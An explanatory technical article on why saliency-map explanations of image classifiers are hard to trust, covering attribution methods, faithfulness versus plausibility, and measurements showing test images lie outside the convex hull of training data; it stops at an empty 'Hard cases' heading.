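# Why explanations of image classifiers are hard: out-of-distribution inputs and the convex hull of training data

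## What an image classifier computes and what a saliency map says about it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "pomeranian" or "tennis ball". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on labelled examples. Training produces accurate classifiers but doesn't explain how they arrive at a label. Many researchers therefore try to explain individual decisions after the classifier has made them. For images, they usually produce a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture to mark the pixels that mattered most for the label. Researchers disagree about how much to trust these maps, and much of the disagreement concerns pictures that look nothing like the classifier's training images.

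### Images as points, classifiers as functions

A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, shrank each photograph until its shorter side measured 256 pixels, then cut out squares of 224 by 224 pixels, a format that is still common. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each square consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Listed in a fixed order, these numbers form a vector $x$, which is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions called pixel space. Moving along one axis changes one colour value of one pixel. Every possible picture of that size is a point in this space, including the coloured static produced by choosing each number at random. With the usual 256 levels per colour value, there are $256^{150{,}528}$ such pictures, a number more than 362,000 digits long.

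A classifier is a function on this space. For every class $c$ it returns a number $f_c(x)$, the class score, and a last step called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

Some explanation methods use a class's score and others use its probability. The two can move differently, because a class's probability can rise when only the scores of other classes fall. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses raw scores for that reason when generating images typical of a class. The classifier assigns both scores and probabilities to every point in pixel space, so it returns a full set of probabilities for static just as it does for a picture of a dog.

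Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers in small steps so that it assigns higher probability to the correct labels for these photographs. Researchers then measure its accuracy on a separate test set. The standard theory treats the images in both sets as independent draws from one process. For ImageNet, that process is roughly people taking photographs and putting them online, and annotators sorting them. Test accuracy estimates how well the network will classify new images from the same process. An out-of-distribution input is an image that this process would almost never produce.

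### Maps made from gradients

An attribution method takes a classifier, an image and a class, and gives each pixel or region a score for its contribution to the prediction. A saliency map shows those scores as a picture. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* also lists "sensitivity map", "pixel attribution map" and several other names for much the same thing.

Simonyan and colleagues began from a case in which the answer is easy. Suppose the class score were linear, $f_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$. The size of each weight in $w$ would then show how much the corresponding pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the score. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, so they kept the largest in absolute value:

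$$M_{ij} = \max_{k} \left| \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_{ijk}}(x_0) \right|$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's row and column, and $k$ is its colour channel. A bright spot on the map marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map, so the plain gradient takes very little compute.

Its weakness shows up in a function of one variable, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use as a counterexample. Let $f(x)$ equal $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stay at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the function is flat, its derivative is zero, and the gradient assigns the input no importance, although raising the input from 0 to 2 is what took the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a reference image $x'$, the baseline, to the actual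 image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the derivative is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the input's attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the full change in the output. The attributions always sum to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, a property called completeness. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues used a black picture as the baseline, so the points along the line are copies of the photograph at every brightness from black to normal. The method needs the gradient at about 20 to 300 of these points.

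*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) also uses gradients but follows them back only to the network's last convolutional layer, whose coarse grid (14 by 14 in the networks of the time) still matches the layout of the picture.

### Maps made by removing parts of the image

The other family needs no access to the network's interior. It changes the picture, runs the classifier again and compares the outputs. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. If $x_{\setminus R}$ is the photograph with region $R$ under the square, the importance of the region is the drop

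$$p_c(x) - p_c(x_{\setminus R})$$

Occlusion is a technique that covers part of an image with a square and records the classifier's top label for each position of the square. In one photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, the top label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions, but changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible.

A single square misses cases in which two regions can stand in for each other, since hiding either alone changes little. RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hides many regions at once and at random. A random mask $M$ keeps some pixels and darkens the rest towards black. The importance of pixel $\lambda$ is the classifier's average output over the masks that keep it:

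$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p_c(x \odot M)\;\big|\;M(\lambda) = 1\,\big]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies picture and mask pixel by pixel. To build a mask, the procedure switches the cells of a small grid on or off at random and enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image, which avoids hard edges. Petsiuk and colleagues applied it to a photograph of sheep in which a standard network had also found a cow. The map for "cow" lit up on the one black sheep, and they suggest that the training set held few black sheep.

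LIME replaces the average with a regression. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any kind of data. For images, *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) divides the procedure into segmentation, perturbation and a local fit. An algorithm cuts the picture into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME then greys out random sets of them and runs the classifier on each altered picture $z$. Finally it fits a linear function $g$ to the outputs, with more weight on pictures that resemble the original, by keeping this sum small:

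$$\sum_{z} e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\big(p_c(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

$D$ is a distance between pictures, $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance, and $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros recording which superpixels remain. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores, and a penalty keeps their number small enough for a person to understand. The default settings, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), are 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered pictures. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no matter how many samples are used.

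Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several earlier explanation methods under this scheme and named the result SHAP. Let $N$ be the set of $d$ features, say superpixels, and let $v(S)$ be the classifier's output when only the features in $S$ are present. Feature $i$ then receives

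$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is what feature $i$ adds when it joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly those features come before it when all $d$ features are put in random order. With 50 superpixels, the formula involves $2^{50}$ subsets, over a thousand trillion, so every practical version samples subsets. The formula also requires a definition of "absent", because an ordinary classifier accepts only complete images. One approximation that Lundberg and Lee discuss replaces the absent features with values from the training data and averages the classifier's outputs.

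Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both divide a fixed total among the inputs, but they can disagree even when neither contains a mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value everywhere on the line between the baseline and the input. Shapley values assign half to each input because neither raises the output alone. The researchers considered a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

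*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places 26 published methods in the removal family. They differ in how they remove a feature, which model output they track and how they combine the results into a score for each feature. The paper also notes that a gradient measures the effect of an infinitely small change to the input. The plain gradient is therefore computed at the original picture, while occlusion, RISE, LIME and SHAP run the model on pictures well away from it.

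### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

A saliency map can look right to people and still misrepresent how the classifier reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. They wrote about natural language processing, but the distinction applies equally well to image classifiers. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as the power to convince, regardless of whether the prediction is correct or the explanation is faithful.

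Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. A map highlighting the animal's muzzle would therefore have been plausible but false. The LIME maps highlighted the snow. Before seeing the maps, 10 of 27 graduate students with training in machine learning trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The researchers could show that the maps were right only because they had planted the flaw themselves.

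Usually nobody knows in advance which parts of an image a classifier relies on. *Saliency Maps* includes a photograph of a dog beside a book, which a standard network labelled "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The Grad-CAM map highlighted only the area of the book. The chapter says this "makes no sense at all", which is a fair judgement of the map's plausibility, but the map may still be faithful, since the network may have responded to the book. Tests that compare a map with a hand-drawn box around the object have the same problem. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that a classifier might detect cows by the grass, in which case a faithful map would fail the test.

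Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and not need one. They also reject better decisions by users as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system for text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to rely on the model, even though the highlights are unrelated to its reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. They also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, and want faithfulness judged by degree rather than as yes or no.

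### The argument from sparse training data

One criticism of saliency maps is that pixel space itself makes them liable to be unfaithful. The argument has four premises.

1. **Training images cover a minute part of pixel space.** A training set supplies about a million points in a space of 150,528 dimensions. How to measure the coverage is a question in its own right; one yardstick is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training images.

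2. **Training therefore leaves the classifier's behaviour over most of that space undetermined.** A deep-learning textbook from the publisher Manning states a strong version, that such models can make sense only of inputs very close to their training data.

3. **Attribution methods read that behaviour.** They compute their scores from darkened photographs, or from photographs with patches missing. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the point about Integrated Gradients: near a black baseline the line runs outside the data, where training does not constrain the gradients. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, are more guarded and report the worry as something that "some argue".

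4. **The usual tests of attributions read it too.** A common test deletes the pixels with the highest scores and checks whether the classifier's output falls. Sundararajan and colleagues objected in 2017 that the output might fall "simply because the network has never seen anything like it in training".

A saliency map may therefore reflect how the classifier responds to pictures nobody would ever show it, rather than why it gave this picture its label. A good test result would not show which, because the test would depend on the classifier's response to the same kind of picture.

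## Do test images lie inside the convex hull of the training images?

Premise 1 needs a definition of what it would take to cover part of pixel space, and the convex hull supplies one. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them all. For training images $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is the set of all their weighted averages:

$$\mathrm{Hull}(x_1,\dots,x_N) = \Big\{ \sum_{i} \alpha_i x_i \;:\; \alpha_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \alpha_i = 1 \Big\}$$

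A weighted average of photographs, such as 70% of a beach photo and 30% of a dog photo, looks like a multiple exposure. A new image lies inside the hull only if some weighted average of training images matches it in every colour value. Prediction is called interpolation inside the hull and extrapolation outside it. Some papers also use "interpolation" to mean fitting the training set with zero error, which does not depend on where a new image lies.

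If the weights may also be negative, the result is the affine hull, the smallest flat subspace that contains all the images. For three points not on one line, the convex hull is a triangle and the affine hull is the plane through them. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses a third term, hyperpolation, for prediction at points outside the affine hull.

When the training set is small, nearly every new image lies outside the hull. $N$ images span at most $N-1$ dimensions, so the hull of the 20 photographs of wolves and huskies in the LIME experiment has no volume in pixel space. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) point out in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* that a new point almost never lands in such a thin set. The standard image collections are larger. MNIST (handwritten digits with 784 grey values each) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs with 3,072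 values each) both have at least 50,000 training images, and ImageNet has more than a million. Their hulls can have volume, so whether a test image lies inside has to be calculated.

### Checking one image and measuring its distance

An image $z$ lies in the convex hull of the training images $x_i$ if there are weights $\alpha_i \ge 0$ that sum to one and satisfy $\sum_i \alpha_i x_i = z$. Checking whether such weights exist is a linear program. Barbiero and colleagues note that this takes polynomial time, whereas listing all the faces of the hull is NP-hard.

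If no such weights exist, then a hyperplane, a flat wall through pixel space, has $z$ on one side and every training image on the other. In symbols, there is a direction $w$ with

$$w \cdot z > w \cdot x_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

Finding one such direction proves that $z$ is outside the convex hull. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, tested images by trying to fit a hyperplane that separates each one from the training set.

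Some images can be shown by hand to lie outside the hull. Suppose one pixel of $z$ is pure black. Every training image with a positive weight must also be pure black at that pixel, because a single brighter one would raise the average. An MNIST digit has hundreds of black background pixels, so only training digits whose strokes stay within its own strokes can have positive weight. If every pixel of every image is either pure black or pure white, no image lies in the hull of any others.

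Linear maps, such as a blur or a crop to a few pixels, give another shortcut for showing that a test image $z$ lies outside the hull. If a weighted average of the training images equals $z$, the same weights still reproduce it after the map is applied to every image. So if the mapped $z$ lies outside the hull of the mapped training images, $z$ lies outside the hull in pixel space. The converse fails because a crop may discard the pixels that put $z$ outside the hull.

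Membership is a yes-or-no matter, and an image can miss the hull by a hair. Yousefzadeh therefore also computed the distance to the nearest point of the hull, by solving

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\| z - \sum_i \alpha_i x_i \Big\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to } \alpha_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

This is ordinary least squares with constraints on the weights. The problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. For CIFAR-10, each test image requires solving for 50,000 weights. Yousefzadeh began with part of the training set, added the rest piece by piece, and checked the standard optimality conditions at the end. A published approximation was faster and estimated the distances well, but its images were too unclear to inspect.

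### Gaussian points

An idealised example shows how strongly the answer depends on dimension. Let all $d$ coordinates of every point come independently from the standard bell curve, for $N$ training points and for one fresh point $x$. The length of $x$ is then close to $\sqrt{d}$. Now project everything onto the line from the centre of the cloud through $x$. The fresh point sits at about $\sqrt{d}$ on that line. Each training point lands at an ordinary draw from the bell curve, which rarely exceeds 4 whatever the dimension. If no training point projects further along than $x$, a wall just short of $x$ separates it from all of them, and $x$ is outside. The expected number that do project further is

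$$N\,Q(\sqrt{d}) \;\approx\; \frac{N\,e^{-d/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi d}}$$

where $Q(t)$ is the share of the bell curve above $t$. With 50,000 training points, this comes to about 39 in 10 dimensions, 0.2 in 20 and 0.001 in 30. Fresh points vary in length and the shorter ones have a better chance, so the share inside the hull falls more gradually than these three numbers suggest.

Even when 39 training points project further than $x$, a hyperplane facing another direction might still separate $x$ from the training data. How likely this is depends on the half-space depth $q(x)$, the smallest probability of any half-space containing $x$. In a Gaussian cloud, that half-space is the one beyond $x$ along its own direction, so $q(x) = Q(\|x\|)$. If $x$ is inside the hull, every half-space containing it must also contain a training point, so its chance of being inside is at most $N q(x)$. *Sharp estimates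 for the Cramér transform of log-concave measures and geometric applications* (Brazitikos and Chasapis, 2024) builds on a bound of this kind that holds for any distribution. *On the deterministic interior body of random polytopes* (2025) gives a bound in the opposite direction. Once $q$ is small enough, $6d\,\tfrac{1}{q}\ln\tfrac{1}{q}$ training points give $x$ a better than even chance of being inside. For a typical point in 20 dimensions, the two bounds place the number needed for even odds between about 130,000 and 390 million. Both limits grow like $e^{d/2}$, apart from slower-growing factors.

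By the rough rule $d = 2\ln N$, every two extra dimensions multiply the required data by about 2.7. 50,000 points are enough up to about 22 dimensions, and five billion, roughly the number of images in the open web collection LAION-5B, are enough up to about 45. Using the exact tail of the bell curve puts these limits nearer 17 and 39. By the rough rule, a hundred thousand times as much data adds about 23 dimensions. In 150,528 dimensions, the required number of points has more than 32,000 digits.

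Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, but in Gaussian data such correlation does not change the chance that a new point lies inside the hull. Brazitikos and Chasapis note that the expected share of the distribution inside the hull stays the same under affine maps, which include stretching, rotating and shearing. If $x$ is a weighted average of the training points before a stretch, the same weights give the stretched $x$ from the stretched points. A direction in which the images barely vary therefore counts as a full dimension, unless the variation is exactly zero and the affine hull loses a dimension.

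### A misquoted theorem about the ball

Images are not Gaussian, and the number of points needed depends on how the points are distributed. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) start with points distributed uniformly in a ball. They cite a theorem, which they attribute to Bárány and Füredi (1988), that a new point almost surely lies inside the hull when $N$ exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$, and almost surely outside when $N$ is smaller. For $d = 100$, the threshold would be about $10^{13}$ points.

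That is far too low. Take a ball of radius 1 and a fresh point at distance $r$ from its centre. The points that project further than this one fill a cap of the ball. The cap fits into a smaller ball of radius $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so it holds at most $(1-r^2)^{d/2}$ of the volume. In 100 dimensions nearly all the volume lies close to the surface, and half of all points have $r$ above 0.993. At that median radius the cap holds at most about $10^{-93}$ of the volume, and $10^{13}$ training points have practically no chance of hitting it. A few fresh points lie much nearer the centre and have larger caps, so the bound should be averaged over all radii:

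$$P(\text{inside}) \;\le\; N\int_0^1 d\,r^{d-1}(1-r^2)^{d/2}\,dr \;=\; \frac{N}{\binom{d}{d/2}}$$

for even $d$. With $10^{13}$ points in 100 dimensions the right-hand side is about $10^{-16}$. A thousand times as many points would still leave it near $10^{-13}$, where the quoted theorem puts the probability close to 1.

Bárány and Füredi instead asked whether all $N$ points are corners of their own hull, so that none lies inside the hull of the rest. Balestriero and colleagues describe this "convex position" problem later in their paper. The cap bound shows why $2^{d/2}$ is the right scale for it. The chance that any one point lies inside the hull of the others is at most of order $N/2^d$, ignoring factors that grow more slowly. With $N$ points, the expected number inside is about $N^2/2^d$, which reaches 1 when $N$ is near $2^{d/2}$. At that size, one or two unusually central points may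 lie inside, but practically all the others are still corners.

The correct threshold for a fresh point comes from Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*. They prove that if the number of points grows like

$$N = \left(\frac{d}{2t}\right)^{d/2}$$

for a fixed $t > 0$, the hull's expected share of the ball tends to $e^{-t}$. For uniformly spread points this share is also the chance that the hull captures a fresh point. Even odds correspond to $t = \ln 2$, which for $d = 100$ means about $10^{93}$ points. About half of those points would still be corners. The conclusion that Balestriero and colleagues draw from their theorem survives the correction, since the true requirement is higher than theirs by some eighty powers of ten.

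The threshold is lower for a cube. Brazitikos and Chasapis restate a theorem by Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid that puts it at $\kappa^d$, where $\kappa = 2\pi e^{-\gamma - 1/2} \approx 2.14$ and $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) proves that exponentially many points also suffice for a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle.

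| Distribution of the points | Points needed, roughly | For $d = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $e^{d/2}$ | $10^{22}$ |
| Uniform in a cube | $2.14^d$ | $10^{33}$ |
| Uniform in a ball | $(d/1.39)^{d/2}$ | $10^{93}$ |

Pixel space is a cube, because every colour value has a minimum and a maximum. If the training points are random corners of the cube, Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid's threshold for filling its volume drops to about $1.21^d$, or some 240 million points in 100 dimensions. (*Discrete log-concavity and threshold phenomena for atomic measures* (2026) supplies a step that was missing from their proof.) But corners are pictures in pure black and white, and a corner that is not in the training set never lies inside the hull of those that are. The hull can therefore fill nearly all of the cube and still contain no new images of this kind. For real photographs, the thresholds are a rough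 guide at best, so we have to measure whether test images lie inside the hull.

### Measurements on MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet

Balestriero and colleagues measured how the share of test images inside the hull changes with the number of values kept from each image. They reduced the images in two ways, by cutting a patch from the centre and by blurring and shrinking the whole image. Both methods kept up to 147 values, which is less than 1% of an ImageNet image, 5% of a CIFAR image and 19% of an MNIST image. On all three datasets, the share inside the hull fell roughly exponentially as the number of values grew, and it was negligible well below full image size. Cropping, blurring and shrinking are linear maps, so every test image that lay outside the hull after reduction also lies outside it in pixel space.

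They then turned each image into 512 numbers in three ways. One was a random linear mixture of the pixels. The other two used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, once with random untrained weights and once after training on ImageNet. From the 512 numbers they picked 10, 20 or 30 at random and counted the test images inside the convex hull of the training images. The entries below are the percentages of test images inside the hull for 10, 20 and 30 numbers.

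| Images (training set) | Random mixture of pixels | Untrained ResNet-18 | Trained ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (50,000) | 83 / 12 / 0 | 94 / 21 / 0 | 95 / 52 / 14 |
| CIFAR (50,000) | 89 / 41 / 15 | 88 / 23 / 0 | 92 / 21 / 0 |
| ImageNet (1 million) | 81 / 48 / 22 | 91 / 30 / 3 | 90 / 26 / 1 |

The share of test images inside the hull falls sharply between 10 and 30 dimensions, roughly as in the Gaussian example. For Gaussian data with 50,000 training points, averaging the bound $Nq(x)$ over fresh points shows that at most about 7% lie inside in 30 dimensions, while the share for random mixtures of CIFAR pixels is 15%. More photographs must therefore lie near the middle of the cloud than a Gaussian would allow, probably low-contrast ones. Some of the entries are also noisy. The 52% and 14% for MNIST in the trained network have uncertainties of 17 and 12 percentage points, presumably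 because the results depend heavily on which of the 512 numbers are randomly chosen.

The 30 numbers per image in the first column are linear combinations of its pixels, so any test image outside the hull in that column is also outside it in pixel space. At least 85% of CIFAR test images and 78% of ImageNet test images therefore lie outside the hull in pixel space. The other two columns give no such bound because a network is not a linear map.

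Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the amount of data needed for new points to fall inside the convex hull grows exponentially with the dimension of the data's affine hull, whatever the dimension of the data manifold. They were testing a common reply, that photographs occupy only a thin, curved region of pixel space (the manifold) whose own dimension may be low. They simulated three kinds of data, with 500,000 random trials each: an ordinary Gaussian cloud, a Gaussian cloud confined to a flat four-dimensional subspace of a larger space, and a one-dimensional path that winds around a simplex and so touches every dimension of the surrounding space. Adding dimensions to the surrounding space did not change the amount of data needed for the flat cloud, but increased it for the winding path.

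This conclusion is right that the manifold's own dimension does not determine whether new points fall inside the hull. A circle is one-dimensional, yet no point on it lies in the convex hull of other points on it, because every chord cuts through the interior. The claim that the amount of data needed grows exponentially is too general. On the circle, no amount of data is enough, although the affine hull has only two dimensions. On a path made of straight edges, a new point is inside the hull once training points lie on both sides of it on the same edge, so the number of points needed grows only in proportion to the number of edges. The amount of data needed therefore depends on how the manifold bends as well as on the dimension of its affine hull.

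Balestriero and colleagues also use the affine hull to explain the different slopes for the three collections. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, needs the fewest directions to account for 90% to 99% of the variance in ImageNet patches and the most in MNIST patches, and the share inside the hull falls most slowly for ImageNet. This supports their explanation loosely at best, because hull membership depends on every direction, however little variance it accounts for.

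Two-dimensional plots of a data set don't help in judging whether a point lies inside the convex hull of the others. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods, including t-SNE, to plot all the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions. Each corner lies outside the hull of the others, but in the plots many appear to be surrounded by other corners.

### How far outside the test images lie

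Using complete images, Yousefzadeh found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the hull. The same was true after a wavelet transform, which represents an image as patterns at different scales, even when he kept only a small subset of the wavelet coefficients.

For CIFAR-10, the farthest test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, with colour values running from 0 to 255. This distance is equivalent to changing each of the image's 3,072 values by about 63 levels. The hull's diameter, the distance between the two training images farthest apart, was 13,621 units. Yousefzadeh reports that the first distance is about 27% of the second, though dividing these rounded figures gives about 26%, and he describes the task as extrapolation "to some moderate degree".

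Distances look small relative to the diameter because the diameter is the distance between two training images that are close to opposite extremes. No two CIFAR-sized images can be more than $255\sqrt{3072} \approx 14{,}134$ apart, the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. The average distance between two training images was 4,838, and the closest pair were 701 apart. The farthest test image is 72% as far from the hull as two random training images are from each other on average, which is harder to call moderate. However, this is the worst case, and the distances of all the test images formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution below it.

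The point of the hull nearest to a test image is itself an image, typically a weighted average of a few training images. In one of Yousefzadeh's examples, 26 of the 50,000 training images had a positive weight. Subtracting this average from the test image shows the difference between them, which in his examples was plainly visible and related to the object in the photograph. The nearest single training image was considerably farther from the test image, and its differences from the test image had little to do with the object.

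Yousefzadeh tested whether any set of points this size would give the same result by shuffling the pixel values of all the images and repeating the measurement. The shuffled test images also lay outside the hull of the shuffled training images, and he reports that they were "orders of magnitude" farther away. Entirely random images lay farther still. He gives no figures, and the phrase cannot be literally true of the farthest photographs, which lie 3,500 units from their hull, because pixel space is only four times that wide. By the projection argument, an image of random static should lie roughly 3,800 to 4,100 units from the hull of 50,000 others. The most remote CIFAR-10 photographs are therefore not much nearer to their hull than static is to its own, so any large contrast has to come from more typical photographs. Even so, the comparison shows that ordinary photographs are closer to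 other photographs than static is to other static, although both lie outside their hulls.

### The hull inside a network

A network transforms pixels layer by layer, so the hull should arguably be measured in its internal layers. Yousefzadeh tried this with a residual network trained on CIFAR-10. All test images were outside the hull in a 4,096-dimensional internal layer, and they were still outside after the last pooling step had reduced each image to 64 numbers. He concluded that there was "no trace" of a low-dimensional space in which the network merely interpolates.

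The hull in the 64-dimensional layer is much closer to the test images than the hull in pixel space, in the ways that affect the label. In *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, Yousefzadeh (2022) moved each test image to the nearest point of the hull, once in pixel space and once in the layer, and had the network classify the results. The move cut accuracy from above 90% to 33% in pixel space but left it unchanged in the layer. Of the training images mixed to form the nearest point, 78% had the same label as the test image in the layer, compared with 27% in pixel space, where a picture of a cat might be approximated by cars and deer.

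Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argued that even these layers have more dimensions than the networks use. He trained several networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with a last hidden layer of 128 units, and then trained an autoencoder on that layer's activity. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the input from them. When he fed the reconstructed activity back into the original classifier, 8 numbers, and in some cases 4, were enough to preserve its accuracy. With those numbers as coordinates, nearly all test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images, compared with about half when he used 16 coordinates.

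His result does not contradict the others, because he measured in different coordinates. For example, suppose two units respond to a stimulus that varies along a single scale, and training covers only the two ends of the scale. Every stimulus in between lies inside the hull on that scale. But when the same stimuli are plotted by the two units' responses, they trace an arc. The hull is then only the straight line between the arc's ends, so the stimuli in between lie outside it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes the similar view that most predictions of deep networks are probably both close to interpolation on the manifold and outside the convex hull.

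The number of dimensions alone explains much of both findings. If 50,000 points are drawn from a Gaussian in 8 dimensions, well over a hundred of them will lie farther out than a typical new point, measured along the direction from the center to that point. In 16 dimensions, only one or two will. So even in data with no structure, new points would go from mostly inside the hull to uncertain over the range that Bonnasse-Gahot tested, and by 64 dimensions they would be very unlikely to lie inside. Whether test images lie inside the hull is therefore weak evidence of what a network has learned. Bonnasse-Gahot's finding that so few coordinates preserve the accuracy is more informative.

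Hull membership also does not predict errors well. Bonnasse-Gahot compared it with distance to the nearest training image in the 16-dimensional case, where test images fell both inside and outside the hull. Distance was the better predictor of whether the network would classify an image correctly, except under some distance measures for one type of network that did poorly on CIFAR-10. Images inside the hull but far from any training image were at risk of being misclassified, while those just outside it with close neighbours usually were not. Barbiero and colleagues had earlier found a modest effect of the hull in 109 public data sets with 2 to 3,758 features. Average scores on F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, were 0.82 inside the hull and 0.78 outside for logistic regression, 0.85 and 0.76 for support vector machines, and 0.88 and 0.82 for random forests.

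Premise 1 is therefore correct for pixel space, but it applies to unmodified test photographs as much as to photographs with a grey square pasted over them. All the CIFAR-10 test images lay outside the hull, and Yousefzadeh's network still labelled more than 90% of them correctly. Lying outside the hull therefore cannot by itself make a classifier's response unreliable, and it is not the same as being out of distribution.

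## Four meanings of "far from the training data"

A warning that a classifier is unreliable far from its training data can mean four different things. The image may lie outside the convex hull of the training images, outside their affine hull, off the data manifold, or outside the distribution that produced them. These meanings differ for photographs, but they nearly coincide for a round cloud of dots on paper, which is probably why people treat them as the same.

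### Two hulls, a manifold and a distribution

In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses "extrapolation" only for prediction outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull, and "hyperpolation" for prediction outside both. Balestriero and colleagues, like most writers on the subject, use "extrapolation" for everything outside the convex hull.

Ord shows that hyperpolation sometimes works, even though the data do not vary at all in the new direction. Suppose measurements along a straight line follow the curve $\cos\sqrt{x^2+400}$. This is a slice, taken 20 units from the centre, through the circular ripple $\cos\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$. Anyone who recognises the ripple can predict its height at points off the line. Infinitely many other surfaces contain the same slice, so the prediction depends on a preference for simple surfaces. Ord points out that interpolation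 and extrapolation need such preferences too.

For images, the affine hull excludes very little. ImageNet has far more photographs than the 150,529 needed to span pixel space, and camera noise makes it very unlikely that they all lie in a smaller flat subspace. If they don't, their affine hull is all of pixel space, including images of static. The hull is smaller when some pixel never varies. In MNIST, the corner pixels are black in every training digit, so a digit with a grey speck in the corner lies outside the affine hull.

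Ord illustrates the manifold with the positions of mobile phones. In three-dimensional space, these lie close to the Earth's surface, which is a curved two-dimensional sheet. Their convex hull is roughly the solid globe, so it includes the Earth's core, although no phone has ever been there. For such cases, Ord suggests redefining interpolation and extrapolation as following great circles along the surface, and hyperpolation as moving up or down from it. He adds that on a sphere, interpolation and extrapolation may differ only in degree, because a polygon divides the surface into two finite parts and it isn't obvious which is the inside.

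The manifold is where images can lie, and the distribution describes how often a particular process puts them there. Whether an image is out of distribution therefore depends on the training process. If the training procedure pastes grey squares onto photographs, photographs with grey squares are in distribution. A liver scan is a real image, but the process that collected CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle images, would not produce one. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021) describes a classifier that labels such a scan "truck" with 100% confidence. The paper uses "scope" for the part of pixel space that belongs to a classifier's task, and proposes judging the classifier only there.

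### Hard cases

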